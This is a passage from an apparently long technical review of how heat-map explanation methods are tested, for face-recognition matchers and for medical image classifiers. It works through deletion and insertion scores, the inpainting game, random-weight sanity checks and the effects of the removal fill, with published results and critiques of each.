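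Deletion scores also depend on the mix of genuine and impostor pairs. Lu and colleagues test similarity maps on genuine pairs only, so accuracy can fall to zero. If half the pairs are impostors, a matcher that rejects everything still gets 50% right. With steps of 10%, the best deletion area a map could normally achieve for a perfect matcher would then be 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.525, or 52.5%. A score of 55% would therefore be excellent on this test but poor on one with only genuine pairs.

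### Comparison with a random order

An area is easier to interpret next to the area for pixels removed in a random order. Ozturk and colleagues include this control for genuine pairs from LFW, using a standard matcher called ArcFace:

| Order of pixels | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| xSSAB | 0.660 | 0.481 |
| xFace | 0.787 | 0.282 |

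The two random scores agree because restoring 30% of the pixels at random leaves the same kind of image as removing 70% at random. xSSAB is clearly better than random on deletion but not on insertion. The same was true on a benchmark of frontal and profile faces, where its insertion score was 0.588 against 0.601 for random order. One possible reason is that xSSAB uses gradients at the intact image, and a complete face's score may be most sensitive to pixels that are not enough to identify the face on their own.

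xFace does much better on average, but Ozturk and colleagues found that its scores fell to the level of chance for some pairs. An examiner who sees one map can't tell from the average whether it is one of the bad ones.

Their own patch-based matcher got the best scores in the comparison, 0.822 and 0.199, but it uses a different network, and Lu and colleagues warn that such scores are not directly comparable between matchers. If a network's match score falls faster as pixels are removed, its heat maps will look better even if they rank the pixels no more faithfully.

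Lu and colleagues compared nine methods on the same ArcFace matcher. On genuine LFW pairs, CorrRISE had the best (lowest) deletion area, at 23.4%, followed by xFace at 25.5%, FGGB at 25.7% and xSSAB at 27.0%. An adapted Grad-CAM scored 50.0%. CorrRISE also led narrowly on insertion, with 87.15% to xFace's 87.13%. Lu and colleagues conclude that masking methods generally produce more precise similarity maps than gradient methods. The deletion test probably favors CorrRISE, because CorrRISE looks for pixels whose blanking lowers the score and the test then blanks those pixels.

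The order was reversed for dissimilarity maps, where the deletion area on LFW impostor pairs was 45.0% for FGGB and 79.6% for CorrRISE. Lu and colleagues explain that two strangers already have a low similarity score, so hiding part of a face changes the score very little and gives a masking method little information. They added a second score to CorrRISE, from a composite image that mixes the two faces, which reduced its deletion area to 63.7%.

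A low deletion area is hard to interpret for impostor pairs. The matcher can only get such a pair wrong by accepting it, and there is no obvious reason why blanking one person's distinctive features should make that person match someone else. The blanking itself may contribute to the low area, since shared black patches can make two unrelated faces match.

To test identification, they averaged the probe's maps against its five most similar gallery images, deleted pixels from the probe, and recorded how often the right person still ranked first. CorrRISE did best again, with an area of 14.3% against 14.7% for FGGB. But an average over five candidates marks what the probe shares with all of them, so it poorly explains why the system chose person A rather than person B.

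An explanation method could also produce convincing maps by always highlighting the middle of the face. To check for this, Lu and colleagues gave the matcher random weights and ran CorrRISE again. The maps became meaningless, as they should.

### The inpainting game

Williford and colleagues designed a test with a known answer in 2020. They started with 561 photographs of 95 people and used software to locate eight regions in each face, including the nose, the mouth and the eyebrows. A second program repainted one region at a time, producing 4,488 altered photographs. From these they assembled 3,648 triplets, each with a probe, a mate and a non-mate, where the non-mate is a copy of a mate image with one region repainted. If that region is the nose, nothing else can explain why the probe matches the mate better than the non-mate.

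The game has five steps:

1. The explanation method receives the triplet and produces a map of the probe.
2. The tester picks a cut-off and selects every pixel above it.
3. The tester replaces those pixels with pixels from a hidden copy of the probe, in which the same region has been repainted to fit the non-mate's new identity.
4. The matcher compares this blended probe with both identities. The map succeeds if the blended probe now matches the non-mate.
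5. The tester repeats this with other cut-offs and records the false alarm rate, the share of pixels outside the repainted region that the map selected.

The probe and its hidden copy differ only inside the repainted region, so selecting pixels outside it can't help to change the identity and only adds false alarms. Williford and colleagues chose not to score maps by their overlap with the region because some pixels in a repainted nose, for example, may not affect identity, and a map shouldn't lose marks for leaving them out. The game is therefore a better test of faithfulness than a localisation score.

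A triplet is useful only if the matcher treats the repainted face as a different person. Williford and colleagues required this at a threshold that accepts one impostor pair in 10,000. Most edits were too slight to pass, leaving only 543 triplets of 84 people for one matcher, a ResNet-101.

They tested five methods, all of which need access to the network. Three were existing versions of excitation backprop (EBP), which traces an output back through a network's positive connections. The methods explain a triplet loss, which measures how badly the matcher separates the mate from the non-mate:

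L = max(0, ‖p − m‖² − ‖p − n‖² + α)

Here p, m and n are the embeddings of the probe, mate and non-mate, and α is a safety margin. In the earlier toy gallery, the squared distance from the probe is 0.08 for person A and 0.40 for person B. If A is the mate and α is 0.5, the loss is 0.08 − 0.40 + 0.5 = 0.18. For embeddings of length 1, the difference between the squared distances is −2 times A's lead in similarity (here −2 × 0.16 = −0.32), so an explanation of the loss is also an explanation of A's lead.

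Williford and colleagues developed the other two methods themselves. Subtree EBP finds the points inside the network that affect the loss most and combines their maps. DISE hides two small patches of the probe at a time and weights each mask by how it changes the loss. The table gives the share of triplets in which each method changed the identity, at false alarm rates of 1% and 5%:

| Method | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | LightCNN |
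|---|---|---|---|
| DISE | 43.8%, 81.6% | 44.3%, 76.1% | 20.2%, 58.7% |
| Subtree EBP | 27.4%, 79.2% | 28.5%, 73.5% | 25.0%, 64.3% |
| Truncated contrastive EBP | 16.7%, 58.2% | 20.5%, 53.6% | 13.5%, 55.7% |
| Contrastive EBP | 13.2%, 45.4% | 19.5%, 52.0% | 12.1%, 52.6% |
| EBP | 14.3%, 62.6% | 9.2%, 49.9% | 2.7%, 30.7% |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, even the best method failed on more than half of all triplets. Of the two new methods, DISE changed the identity in 72.3% of eyebrow triplets on ResNet-101 at this rate, while Subtree EBP did so in only 6.5%. Williford and colleagues think this is because Subtree EBP can't separate parts of the face that the network represents together, such as eyes and eyebrows. DISE doesn't have this limitation because it hides pixels directly.

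DISE also has a built-in advantage in this game, because the correct region is always on the face. It uses an initial EBP map to choose where to place its masks, and ignores the lower half of that map to avoid wasting masks on the background. This reduces false alarms, but DISE would be unlikely to reveal that a matcher relied on the background.

Synthetic edits also limit what the game can establish. Repainting a nose may leave unnatural texture or faint seams. If the matcher responds to these, a map that highlights the nose would still score well, and an examiner could wrongly conclude that the matcher had compared the shapes of the two noses. The edits are also confined to one region and large enough to change the identity, while real look-alikes differ in subtle, scattered ways. A method could therefore do well on the game and fail on real look-alikes. Each matcher has its own set of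 surviving triplets, so the columns of the table can't be compared.

Lu and colleagues object to the effort of editing thousands of images, and they used deletion and insertion instead. Ozturk and colleagues also used deletion and insertion, so the comparisons of CorrRISE, xFace and xSSAB have no known answer to check the heat maps against.

### FAME

FAME, which Zhang and Günther published in 2026, adapts a technique for fooling neural networks. It changes the probe gradually to lower its similarity to the gallery image, and marks the pixels that changed most. At each step, it updates the image x̄ by the rule:

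x̄ ← x̄ − η × g / max|g|

Here g is the gradient of the similarity score with respect to the pixels, and η is 1/255, one level of brightness in an ordinary digital image. If three pixels have gradients of 4, −2 and 0, the first gets darker by one level, the second gets brighter by half a level and the third stays the same. After 500 steps, FAME takes the absolute difference between the altered and original images, converts it to grey, blurs it and rescales it so the highest value is 1. For a dissimilarity map, it changes the image to raise the score instead.

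Recomputing the gradient at each step gives more information than a single gradient at the original image, but FAME still measures sensitivity to pixel changes. Attacks of this kind can change a network's output with patterns no examiner would regard as facial features, so changing a pixel can lower the score efficiently even if that pixel contributed little to the original match. The broad, smooth regions in the finished map come partly from the blur. In Zhang and Günther's example, a heavier blur highlighted almost the whole face.

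Zhang and Günther used the same procedure on single grid cells to show that cells in deep face networks respond to pixels far from their own position. They then compared FAME with four other methods on three matchers of different depths, deleting and restoring pixels only in the probe. The table gives deletion and insertion areas, in per cent, for the deepest matcher. "Grad-CAM, cell by cell", like HiResCAM, does not average gradients.

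| Method | Neutral faces | Scarf over mouth | Distant camera | Frontal pairs | Frontal and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.64, 50.60 | 69.48, 80.50 | 54.51, 54.40 | 86.41, 91.94 | 74.91, 85.21 |
| Grad-CAM, cell by cell | 50.60, 52.91 | 59.12, 90.80 | 52.41, 59.48 | 70.17, 96.70 | 59.26, 94.36 |
| CorrRISE | 50.60, 50.00 | 55.52, 93.43 | 51.38, 58.79 | 86.46, 96.81 | 56.31, 96.07 |
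| FGGB | 50.60, 53.63 | 58.17, 86.61 | 52.17, 57.91 | 69.10, 91.39 | 58.66, 90.85 |
| FAME | 50.60, 54.06 | 55.13, 93.43 | 52.73, 60.15 | 65.70, 96.71 | 55.82, 96.24 |

Across all eight test conditions, FAME had the best or joint-best score in 14 of 16 comparisons on this matcher and in 10 of 16 on the shallowest matcher.

Many of the leads are small. On frontal and profile pairs, FAME's deletion area is 0.49 points lower than CorrRISE's. The test has 700 pairs, so the two methods differ by an average of three or four pairs per step. Both scores are also close to 52.5%, the practical minimum for a nearly perfect matcher if half the pairs are impostors.

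On neutral faces, deletion does not separate the methods. Four of the five have the same area, and the fifth differs by 0.04 points. Areas so close to 50% suggest that accuracy was near chance for almost the whole test, whichever pixels were removed. Deletion also separates the methods poorly for the distant camera, where all the areas lie between 51% and 55%. FAME ranked fourth of five there on all three matchers.

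On frontal pairs, CorrRISE has the best insertion area and the worst deletion area. Redundancy could explain this apparent contradiction, as in the example of the two eyes.

The frontal and profile pairs also suggest that, for faces, averaging the gradients harms Grad-CAM more than assuming that each cell depends on the pixels beneath it. Working cell by cell instead of averaging lowers the deletion area from 74.91% to 59.26%, even though this version keeps the assumption. FAME avoids the assumption too, and lowers the area by only another 3.44 points.

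Zhang and Günther were testing their own method, FAME, and they had to rebuild FGGB from its published description because they could not obtain the original code. They did not include a random order in their comparison. FAME took about 3 seconds per pair, while its closest rivals, CorrRISE and FGGB, took 11 and 14 when each method ran one image at a time.

Williford, Lu, Ozturk, Zhang and their colleagues all found that a method of their own ranked first. Researchers know their own method best and tend to choose tests that measure what they designed it to do, so this can happen without carelessness. But a small lead in such a comparison is weak evidence that one map is more faithful than another.

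### One mask for all of a person's photographs

In *Faces in Focus*, Borsukiewicz, Diallo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a heat map identifies pixels that matter across many photographs of the same person. They were interested in privacy, where the aim is to prevent recognition while hiding as little of the face as possible. They compared five existing heat map methods on seven convolutional networks. For each person, they made a map for every pair of photographs and averaged the maps. They then blanked the highest-ranked pixel positions in all of that person's photographs.

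The table shows how often two of the networks still recognised people from LFW after black masks had covered 1% and 5% of each image:

| Method | FaceNet, trained on real faces | IResNet50, trained on synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.965 | 0.952 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.549, 0.540 | 0.951, 0.944 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.746, 0.740 | 0.942, 0.935 |
| S-RISE | 0.903, 0.672 | 0.880, 0.791 |
| CorrRISE | 0.955, 0.848 | 0.931, 0.791 |
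| LayerCAM | 0.965, 0.965 | 0.952, 0.951 |

On FaceNet, Grad-CAM++ was by far the most damaging method when 1% of the pixels were selected. On the network trained on synthetic faces, the two masking methods, S-RISE and CorrRISE, did better. Three IResNet models trained on real faces lost at most half a percentage point when Grad-CAM selected 5% of the pixels.

These results depend heavily on the settings. Borsukiewicz and colleagues then tried different layers and loss functions for the gradient methods and kept those that lowered accuracy most. The most damaging choices lowered accuracy on the same three IResNet models to between 0.425 and 0.450. They ran S-RISE and CorrRISE with the settings from the original papers because tuning them would have taken too much computation. In the final comparison, average LFW accuracy was 0.622 with Grad-CAM++ and 0.954 with CorrRISE, but only Grad-CAM++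 had been tuned.

The methods' ranking also depended on how the researchers masked the selected pixels. When they blacked out 1% of the image, average accuracy before tuning was 0.771 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.923 for S-RISE. When they blurred the selected pixels instead, accuracy was 0.966 for Grad-CAM++, almost the same as with no mask, and 0.939 for S-RISE. They left blurring out of the final comparison because it had little effect.

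The main experiments have no control with randomly placed masks. The "random" condition in the results fills the masked pixels with random values, but their positions still come from the heat map. Without random positions, we can't tell how much of the damage comes from which pixels are masked and how much from having a mask at all.

This control matters because the FaceNet results are odd. Grad-CAM masks covering 0.5% of the image lowered accuracy from 0.965 to 0.747, but masks ten times larger only lowered it to 0.740. Perhaps a tiny mask causes errors for some people and has no effect for others. Some masks may also have been much larger than intended. For example, if a person's map were blank, every pixel would have the same score, and a cut-off that included ties would mask the whole image. Counting the masked pixels for each person would show whether this happened.

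Masks made for one network also worked on others. On a benchmark with large differences in pose, Grad-CAM++ masks made for the FaceNet model in the table reduced its accuracy to 0.051 and that of the other six networks to between 0.042 and 0.147. This is useful for privacy, since the person hiding a face rarely knows which matcher will be used. It is harder to reconcile with the maps being faithful, because masks based on what is particular to one network should usually reduce that network's accuracy more than the others'.

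Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that LayerCAM had almost no effect, even though they had previously proposed an adaptation of it. The effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that reflects the size of the test more than the usefulness of the method.

### Why CorrRISE does well on pairs and poorly across photographs

Lu and colleagues ranked CorrRISE first and Grad-CAM++ near the bottom, while Borsukiewicz and colleagues found almost the opposite. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute the difference to CorrRISE being designed to explain a particular pair of face images. The evidence can differ from pair to pair, even for the same person. In Lu and colleagues' examples, the matcher relied on the cheek for one genuine pair and on an open mouth for another.

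Averaging can then produce a mask that suits none of the pairs. Suppose a person has three pairs of photographs, and CorrRISE gives these values:

| Region | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Cheek | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Chin | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Eyes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The eyes rank highest in the averaged map, so a small mask covers them and leaves the strongest evidence in every pair visible. This can happen even if all three original maps are faithful.

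Mask size probably matters too. On a 112×112 image, 1% is about 125 pixels, but each of CorrRISE's patches covers 900 pixels and it hides ten of them at once. A region may matter when a whole patch is hidden but not when only a seventh of that area is. CorrRISE's results fit this, since on FaceNet its masks lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point at 1% coverage and by almost 12 at 5%. A deletion area averages the effect over all mask sizes, from no pixels removed to all of them.

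The two results therefore don't contradict each other. CorrRISE can explain one comparison well but still do badly at finding a small set of positions that identifies a person in every photograph. A face examiner usually wants to know why the matcher linked two particular images, so the pair test is closer to that question. Researchers could blank 1% of the pixels in the same pairs that produced the maps, and compare the effect with blanking the same number of random pixels. This would show how much of CorrRISE's poor result comes from reusing one mask and how much from the mask being small.

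## Testing medical heat maps: location, dependence on the model, and stability

Researchers can test a medical heat map by checking whether it covers a lesion that a radiologist has outlined, a test that face maps do not allow. They can also test a map without an outline by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, removing parts of the image, or making the map again after a small change.

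### Overlap with a radiologist's outline

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of 10 findings on chest X-rays. They trained three designs of convolutional network on CheXpert, a public collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines on a test set of 668 images, and three others outlined the same findings independently to provide a human benchmark for the maps.

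The main score was intersection over union, the area that the map and the outline share divided by the total area they cover together. If a lesion covers 10 squares of a grid, the map covers 20, and they share 8, the score is 8/22, or 0.36. The second score, the hit rate, is the share of X-rays in which the map's highest point falls inside the outline. It is more lenient because a map can score a hit without covering the whole lesion.

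Grad-CAM on a DenseNet was generally the best combination, but its average overlap was 24.0% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% below. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hit rate. Overlap was worse for small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings. Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is part of the cause, since each cell of a 14×14 grid spans roughly 140 pixels of an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide.

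Grad-CAM beat the radiologists' overlap on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). This is probably due more to inconsistent outlines than to accurate maps, since radiologists often disagree about where such areas end. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding where their outlines matched best, their average overlap was only 0.72.

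The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969 (the chance that a random image with the finding gets a higher score than a random image without it), but its heat maps located them poorly. The map's overlap with the devices was only 0.163, and its highest point missed them in almost two-thirds of cases. A network might recognise a long tube from a short stretch of it, in which case a faithful map would cover only that stretch. This could explain the low overlap, but not why the highest point so often fell outside the device.

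Saporta and colleagues give three possible causes of a low overlap score. The network may have used the wrong part of the image and the map showed this correctly, the network may have used the lesion and the map was wrong, or both may have failed. The score can't distinguish between these causes. The researchers worry most about the second case, where a hospital could reject a sound network because of a bad map. A high score is ambiguous too, as the opacity map in the hospital-marker example showed.

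### Comparison with a map that ignores the patient

A heat map can also overlap with lesions because lesions tend to occur in the same places. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) included a control for this by averaging all the outlines in their training and validation images and using the result as the "map" for every patient. They tested eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one with outlines of collapsed lungs and the other with boxes around pneumonia.

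They scored the maps by lowering a cut-off step by step and recording precision and recall at each step. Precision is the share of pixels above the cut-off that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of pixels inside the outline that are above the cut-off. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, and a perfect map scores 1.

| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
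| Worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the location | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which adds up integrated-gradients scores over whole regions, was the only method that beat the average outline on either set. The other seven did no better than this outline, which is made without using the patient's image, and several did significantly worse. Without this comparison, a score of 0.4 for pneumonia might have looked respectable.

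The last row of the table comes from networks trained on the outlines, a U-Net for collapsed lungs and a RetinaNet for pneumonia. The published version of the study, *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021), therefore recommends such networks for locating abnormalities. This is good advice for finding a collapsed lung, but a U-Net doesn't show what a separate classifier used to detect it. The classifier may have used a chest tube, for example, most of which can lie outside the outline.

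### Moving the map onto the tumour

More recently, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) also found low overlap in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They used a ResNet-50 to sort brain MRI slices into three types of tumour. With ordinary training, the Grad-CAM map's highest point fell inside the tumour in only 27% of slices. They then tried a training method that raised this figure and checked whether the maps also became more faithful.

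The method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, adds a second goal to the training. It flips or crops each scan and makes Grad-CAM maps of the original and changed versions. If the original map highlights the left side, the map of the flipped scan should highlight the right. Training penalizes the network if the two maps don't correspond, or if a scan's map is too similar to those of other scans. Training doesn't use the tumour outlines.

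The data were 3,064 slices from 233 patients, split into five parts so that no patient's slices appeared in both training and testing. IROF in the table is a removal test like deletion, but it removes whole regions of the image, starting with those the map ranks highest.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Map's highest point inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
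| Share of the map's total inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of overlap improved. Of the three measures of faithfulness, insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the standard deviations across the five parts of the data (0.06 to 0.07), so they don't clearly show that faithfulness changed. The results for individual tumour types don't make this clearer. For meningiomas, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41, but insertion got worse, falling from 0.96 to 0.90.

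The insertion and deletion areas both rose by 0.05, which may have little to do with the maps. The two columns describe different networks, and some networks stay more confident than others when part of an image is missing. Those networks get higher insertion and deletion areas regardless of the order in which pixels are added or removed. Deleting pixels from the images in random order and measuring the deletion area for each network would show how much of the change came from the network.

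The network with ordinary training identified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the map's highest point fell inside the tumour in only 7% of those slices. Akter and colleagues cite earlier research showing that information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy, can predict the tumour type in this dataset, so a map that misses the tumour may still correctly show what the network used.

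The study used one dataset, one type of network and one random seed. It also did not measure whether the maps of flipped scans match, although the new training was meant to improve this. These limits don't weaken its main argument, which needs only one case where overlap improved but faithfulness did not.

### Random weights

A heat map should change if the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues used this as a test in *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018). If the new map looks like the old one, the old one cannot have revealed much about what the network learned. Poolpol and colleagues summarise the result as showing that heat maps can be insensitive to the network's weights or to the labels it was trained on. Lu and colleagues used the same check on their face maps.

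A map can survive this treatment because the image itself contributes to many maps. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives more weight to bright pixels, so ribs can stand out against dark lungs even if the gradients are random. The map still looks like a chest, and a reader could take the anatomical detail as a sign that the network had learned the anatomy.

Arun and colleagues applied the test to chest X-rays. They randomised a trained network one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. Their measure, structural similarity, is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. A method passed if the similarity between its original and final maps was lower than the average similarity between its maps of two different X-rays.

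Guided backpropagation produces a gradient map but discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM, and smoothed integrated gradients applies SmoothGrad's averaging to integrated gradients. Each table cell lists the result for collapsed lung, then pneumonia, and the last two columns show the results of retraining.

| Method | Random weights | Retrained, same design | Retrained, different design |
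|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Fail, pass | Fail, fail | Fail, fail |
| SmoothGrad | Fail, pass | Fail, fail | Fail, fail |
| Integrated gradients | Fail, fail | Fail, fail | Fail, fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Fail, pass | Fail, fail | Fail, fail |
| Grad-CAM | Pass, pass | Fail, pass | Fail, pass |
| XRAI | Fail, fail | Pass, pass | Fail, pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Pass, pass | Fail, pass | Fail, fail |
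| Guided Grad-CAM | Pass, pass | Pass, pass | Fail, pass |

XRAI's maps overlapped the lesions best, but the method failed the random-weights test on both sets because its maps changed too little when random weights replaced the trained ones. A hospital that chose its method by overlap would therefore have chosen one that failed this test. Training did have some effect on XRAI, since its maps overlapped the lesions better with trained weights than with random ones.

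On the pneumonia images, maps from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation overlapped the boxes about equally well whether the network was trained or random. Maps from SmoothGrad and its integrated-gradients counterpart overlapped them better when the network was random. The overlap therefore did not come from what the network had learned about pneumonia.

However, the pass mark is stricter for some methods than for others. Suppose one method always colours the middle of the chest, so its maps of two different patients have a similarity of 0.8. If its maps before and after randomising the model's weights have a similarity of 0.7, it passes. A second method produces fine speckles, and its maps of different patients have a similarity of only 0.2. It fails if randomising the weights gives a similarity of 0.3, even though its map changed much more. This may partly explain why noisy gradient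 maps failed on the collapsed-lung images while Grad-CAM passed.

This test can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't prove that a method is faithful. Grad-CAM's map usually changes when the weights do, because it depends on the gradients, which depend on the weights. In the earlier 2×2 example, though, Grad-CAM could still mark a cell that lowered the score.

### Retrained networks

For the last two columns, Arun and colleagues compared maps of the same X-ray from separately trained networks. One test used two InceptionV3 networks with different random starting weights, and the other used an InceptionV3 network and a DenseNet. A method passed if the similarity between its maps was above 0.5.

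When two networks had the same design, the similarity between their heat maps on collapsed-lung images ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. On pneumonia images, it ranged from 0.270 for SmoothGrad to 0.836 for XRAI. When the networks had different designs, XRAI's similarity fell to 0.487 for collapsed lung and 0.754 for pneumonia. A hospital that updates its software could therefore see quite different maps for the same patient, even if the predicted probabilities hardly change.

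These results don't show which maps were unfaithful, since faithful maps should differ if the two networks rely on different evidence. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of different networks need not agree, but they consider some robustness desirable. That is reasonable for a reader who wants to learn about the disease, but less so for an auditor who needs to know whether an update has changed what the network relies on.

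They also compared the heat maps with two separately trained U-Nets, whose outputs had a similarity of 0.976 on the collapsed-lung images. This is a very high standard, because both U-Nets were trained to reproduce the same radiologists' outlines, whereas a classifier is not trained on where the abnormality is.

XRAI was the most repeatable method on both sets, but it was also one of the two methods that failed the random-weights test on both. Some of its consistency may come from the X-ray, which stays the same when the network changes. A researcher could test this by comparing XRAI maps from two networks with random weights. If those maps were also very similar, the repeatability score would be weak evidence about the trained networks.

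### Removing parts of a scan

The removal tests described for face maps also work for medical classifiers, using the class probability instead of the similarity score. They have the same weakness, because the network may be reacting to the unfamiliar blank patches rather than the missing information.

Researchers have tried three ways to solve this problem. The first is ROAR (remove and retrain), from Hooker and colleagues. The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altured images and measures its accuracy. The new network has seen blank patches throughout training, so they are no longer unfamiliar. If accuracy still falls, the missing pixels must have held information that the network couldn't get elsewhere. Poolpol and colleagues report that several heat-map methods performed close to random rankings on this benchmark.

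ROAR can give a faithful map a low score because it tests a different network from the one the map explains. In a hypothetical dataset, every X-ray with an opacity has the hospital marker and no other X-ray does. The original network relies on the marker, and a faithful map highlights it. After the tester erases the markers, the new network learns to use the opacity and is just as accurate. The faithful map would then score no higher than a map that highlights empty background. ROAR measures whether a map covers all the useful information in the data, which can include features the original network didn't use.

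The position of the blank patches can also reveal the diagnosis. If maps of malignant scans highlight a spot inside the breast and maps of healthy scans highlight the edge, the patches will be in different places. The new network can learn to classify the scans from that difference alone, so its accuracy stays high even though the evidence has been removed.

The second approach, ROAD (remove and debias), deals with this by making the removed areas hard to spot. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, a technique called noisy linear imputation. The altered image stays closer to the training data, so the tester can use the original network without retraining it. Poolpol and colleagues describe ROAD as a response to evidence that filling pixels with a fixed value can distort the results. But imputation may put back some of what the tester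 removed. If a map highlights only half of a bright lesion, for example, the fill for that half will take its brightness partly from the other half.

The third approach, attention masking, works only for transformers. The tester stops the other tokens from drawing information from the selected patches, leaving the image itself unchanged. For example, suppose the class token gives three patches attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the tester masks the first patch, its weight becomes zero and the other two rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. This removes the patch's contribution without putting an artificial colour in its place. The network may still behave unusually, because it has probably never processed a scan with patches missing.

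### How the fill changed the result

Poolpol and colleagues compared four kinds of removal on their breast MRI network. On the rescaled scans, where average brightness was 0 and the standard deviation was 1, "black" was −10 and "white" was 10, both outside the range of any test scan. The third fill was the darkest value in each scan, and the fourth option was attention masking. The table gives the deletion areas, where lower is better:

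| Order of removal | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM beat random order by only 0.008 with black patches, and the confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the margin was 0.176 and the intervals were far apart. Both tests used the same network, scans and Grad-CAM maps. A researcher who used only black patches could have concluded that Grad-CAM was useless on this network.

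Most of the difference comes from the random order. Grad-CAM's area stayed between 0.323 and 0.347, while the random area ranged from 0.355 to 0.512. If a network's output did not depend on its input, its three class probabilities would average 1/3, and the random area for black patches is barely higher than that. This suggests that black patches destroyed the network's confidence wherever they were placed, so even a good map could score little better than the random order.

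Poolpol and colleagues write that with fixed fills, the methods perform similarly to random order. Their results support this for black patches but not for white ones, where Grad-CAM beat random order by 0.077 and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. So an extreme fill doesn't always invalidate the test, but the tester can't know in advance which fills will. Including a random order for each fill would show which ones do.

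HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM with every fill. Its mathematical guarantee doesn't extend to transformers, so it is no reason to prefer HiResCAM here.

The comparison also favours methods that produce class-specific maps. To measure this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues applied these methods with absolute gradients and averaged each method's maps over the three classes. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512. Gradient Attention Rollout rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as plain attention rollout at 0.413. Much of the gradient methods' lead therefore came from being class-specific. This is an advantage for a clinician who asks why the scan looks malignant, but it doesn't show that gradients track the flow of information better than attention does.

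One objection is that the classifier was poor. It classified only 57% of 116 test scans correctly and found 53% of the malignant ones. Poolpol and colleagues reply that a good explanation should be faithful even to a bad network. They add that the network did best on the malignant class, with an AUROC of 0.81.

Their reply is correct about the definition of faithfulness, but a weak network still makes the test less informative. If a network starts with a confidence of 0.5 in its answer, that confidence can fall only a little in a deletion test before it reaches 1/3, the level of a guess among three classes. Black patches were found to hide the difference between a good map and a random one, but this effect could also be smaller in a network that tolerates missing patches better.

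### Keeping only the highlighted parts

A related test removes everything except the highlighted regions and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. *MOXIE* (Chowdhury and Dubey, 2026) applied this test to LIME on images of blood cells and skin lesions. LIME makes altered copies of an image by blacking out random segments, and it gives each segment a weight. The study used about 100 segments and 2,500 altered copies per image, and kept the five segments with the highest positive weights.

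In one example, a network gave a skin lesion a 0.99 probability of being a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When only the five segments LIME had selected were visible, the probability fell almost to zero. On the blood-cell images, the probability changed by more than 0.9 in 76% to 80% of cases, depending on how the software had divided the image into segments.

This is a problem for anyone who reads the highlighted segments as the whole reason for the prediction. But LIME's weights estimate how much each segment adds on average when many others are visible, whereas the test blacks out about 95% of the image. As in the breast MRI study, the network may be responding to the black area. The skin images are good evidence of this. The network classified 38 of the 50 as ordinary moles and stayed almost fully confident in that answer with about 1% of the picture visible. It seems to treat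 a nearly black picture as a mole, so a high probability doesn't show that the remaining segments matter.

Chowdhury and Dubey's method, MOXIE, searches for sets of segments that preserve the network's probability while keeping as few segments as possible, and it returns several alternatives. For the basal cell carcinoma, three of these sets kept 15%, 22% and 36% of the segments and gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.69, respectively. The larger sets dropped some segments that the smaller ones kept, and included skin around the lesion and parts of the image border.

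The surrounding skin may be evidence that the network uses, or it may just make the picture look less abnormal. The search can't tell these explanations apart because it fills every removed segment with black. MOXIE also scored better than LIME on every image by the study's main measure, but that measure favors methods that produce a range of good compromises between size and probability. MOXIE searches for such a range, while LIME returns a single answer.

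### Small changes to the image

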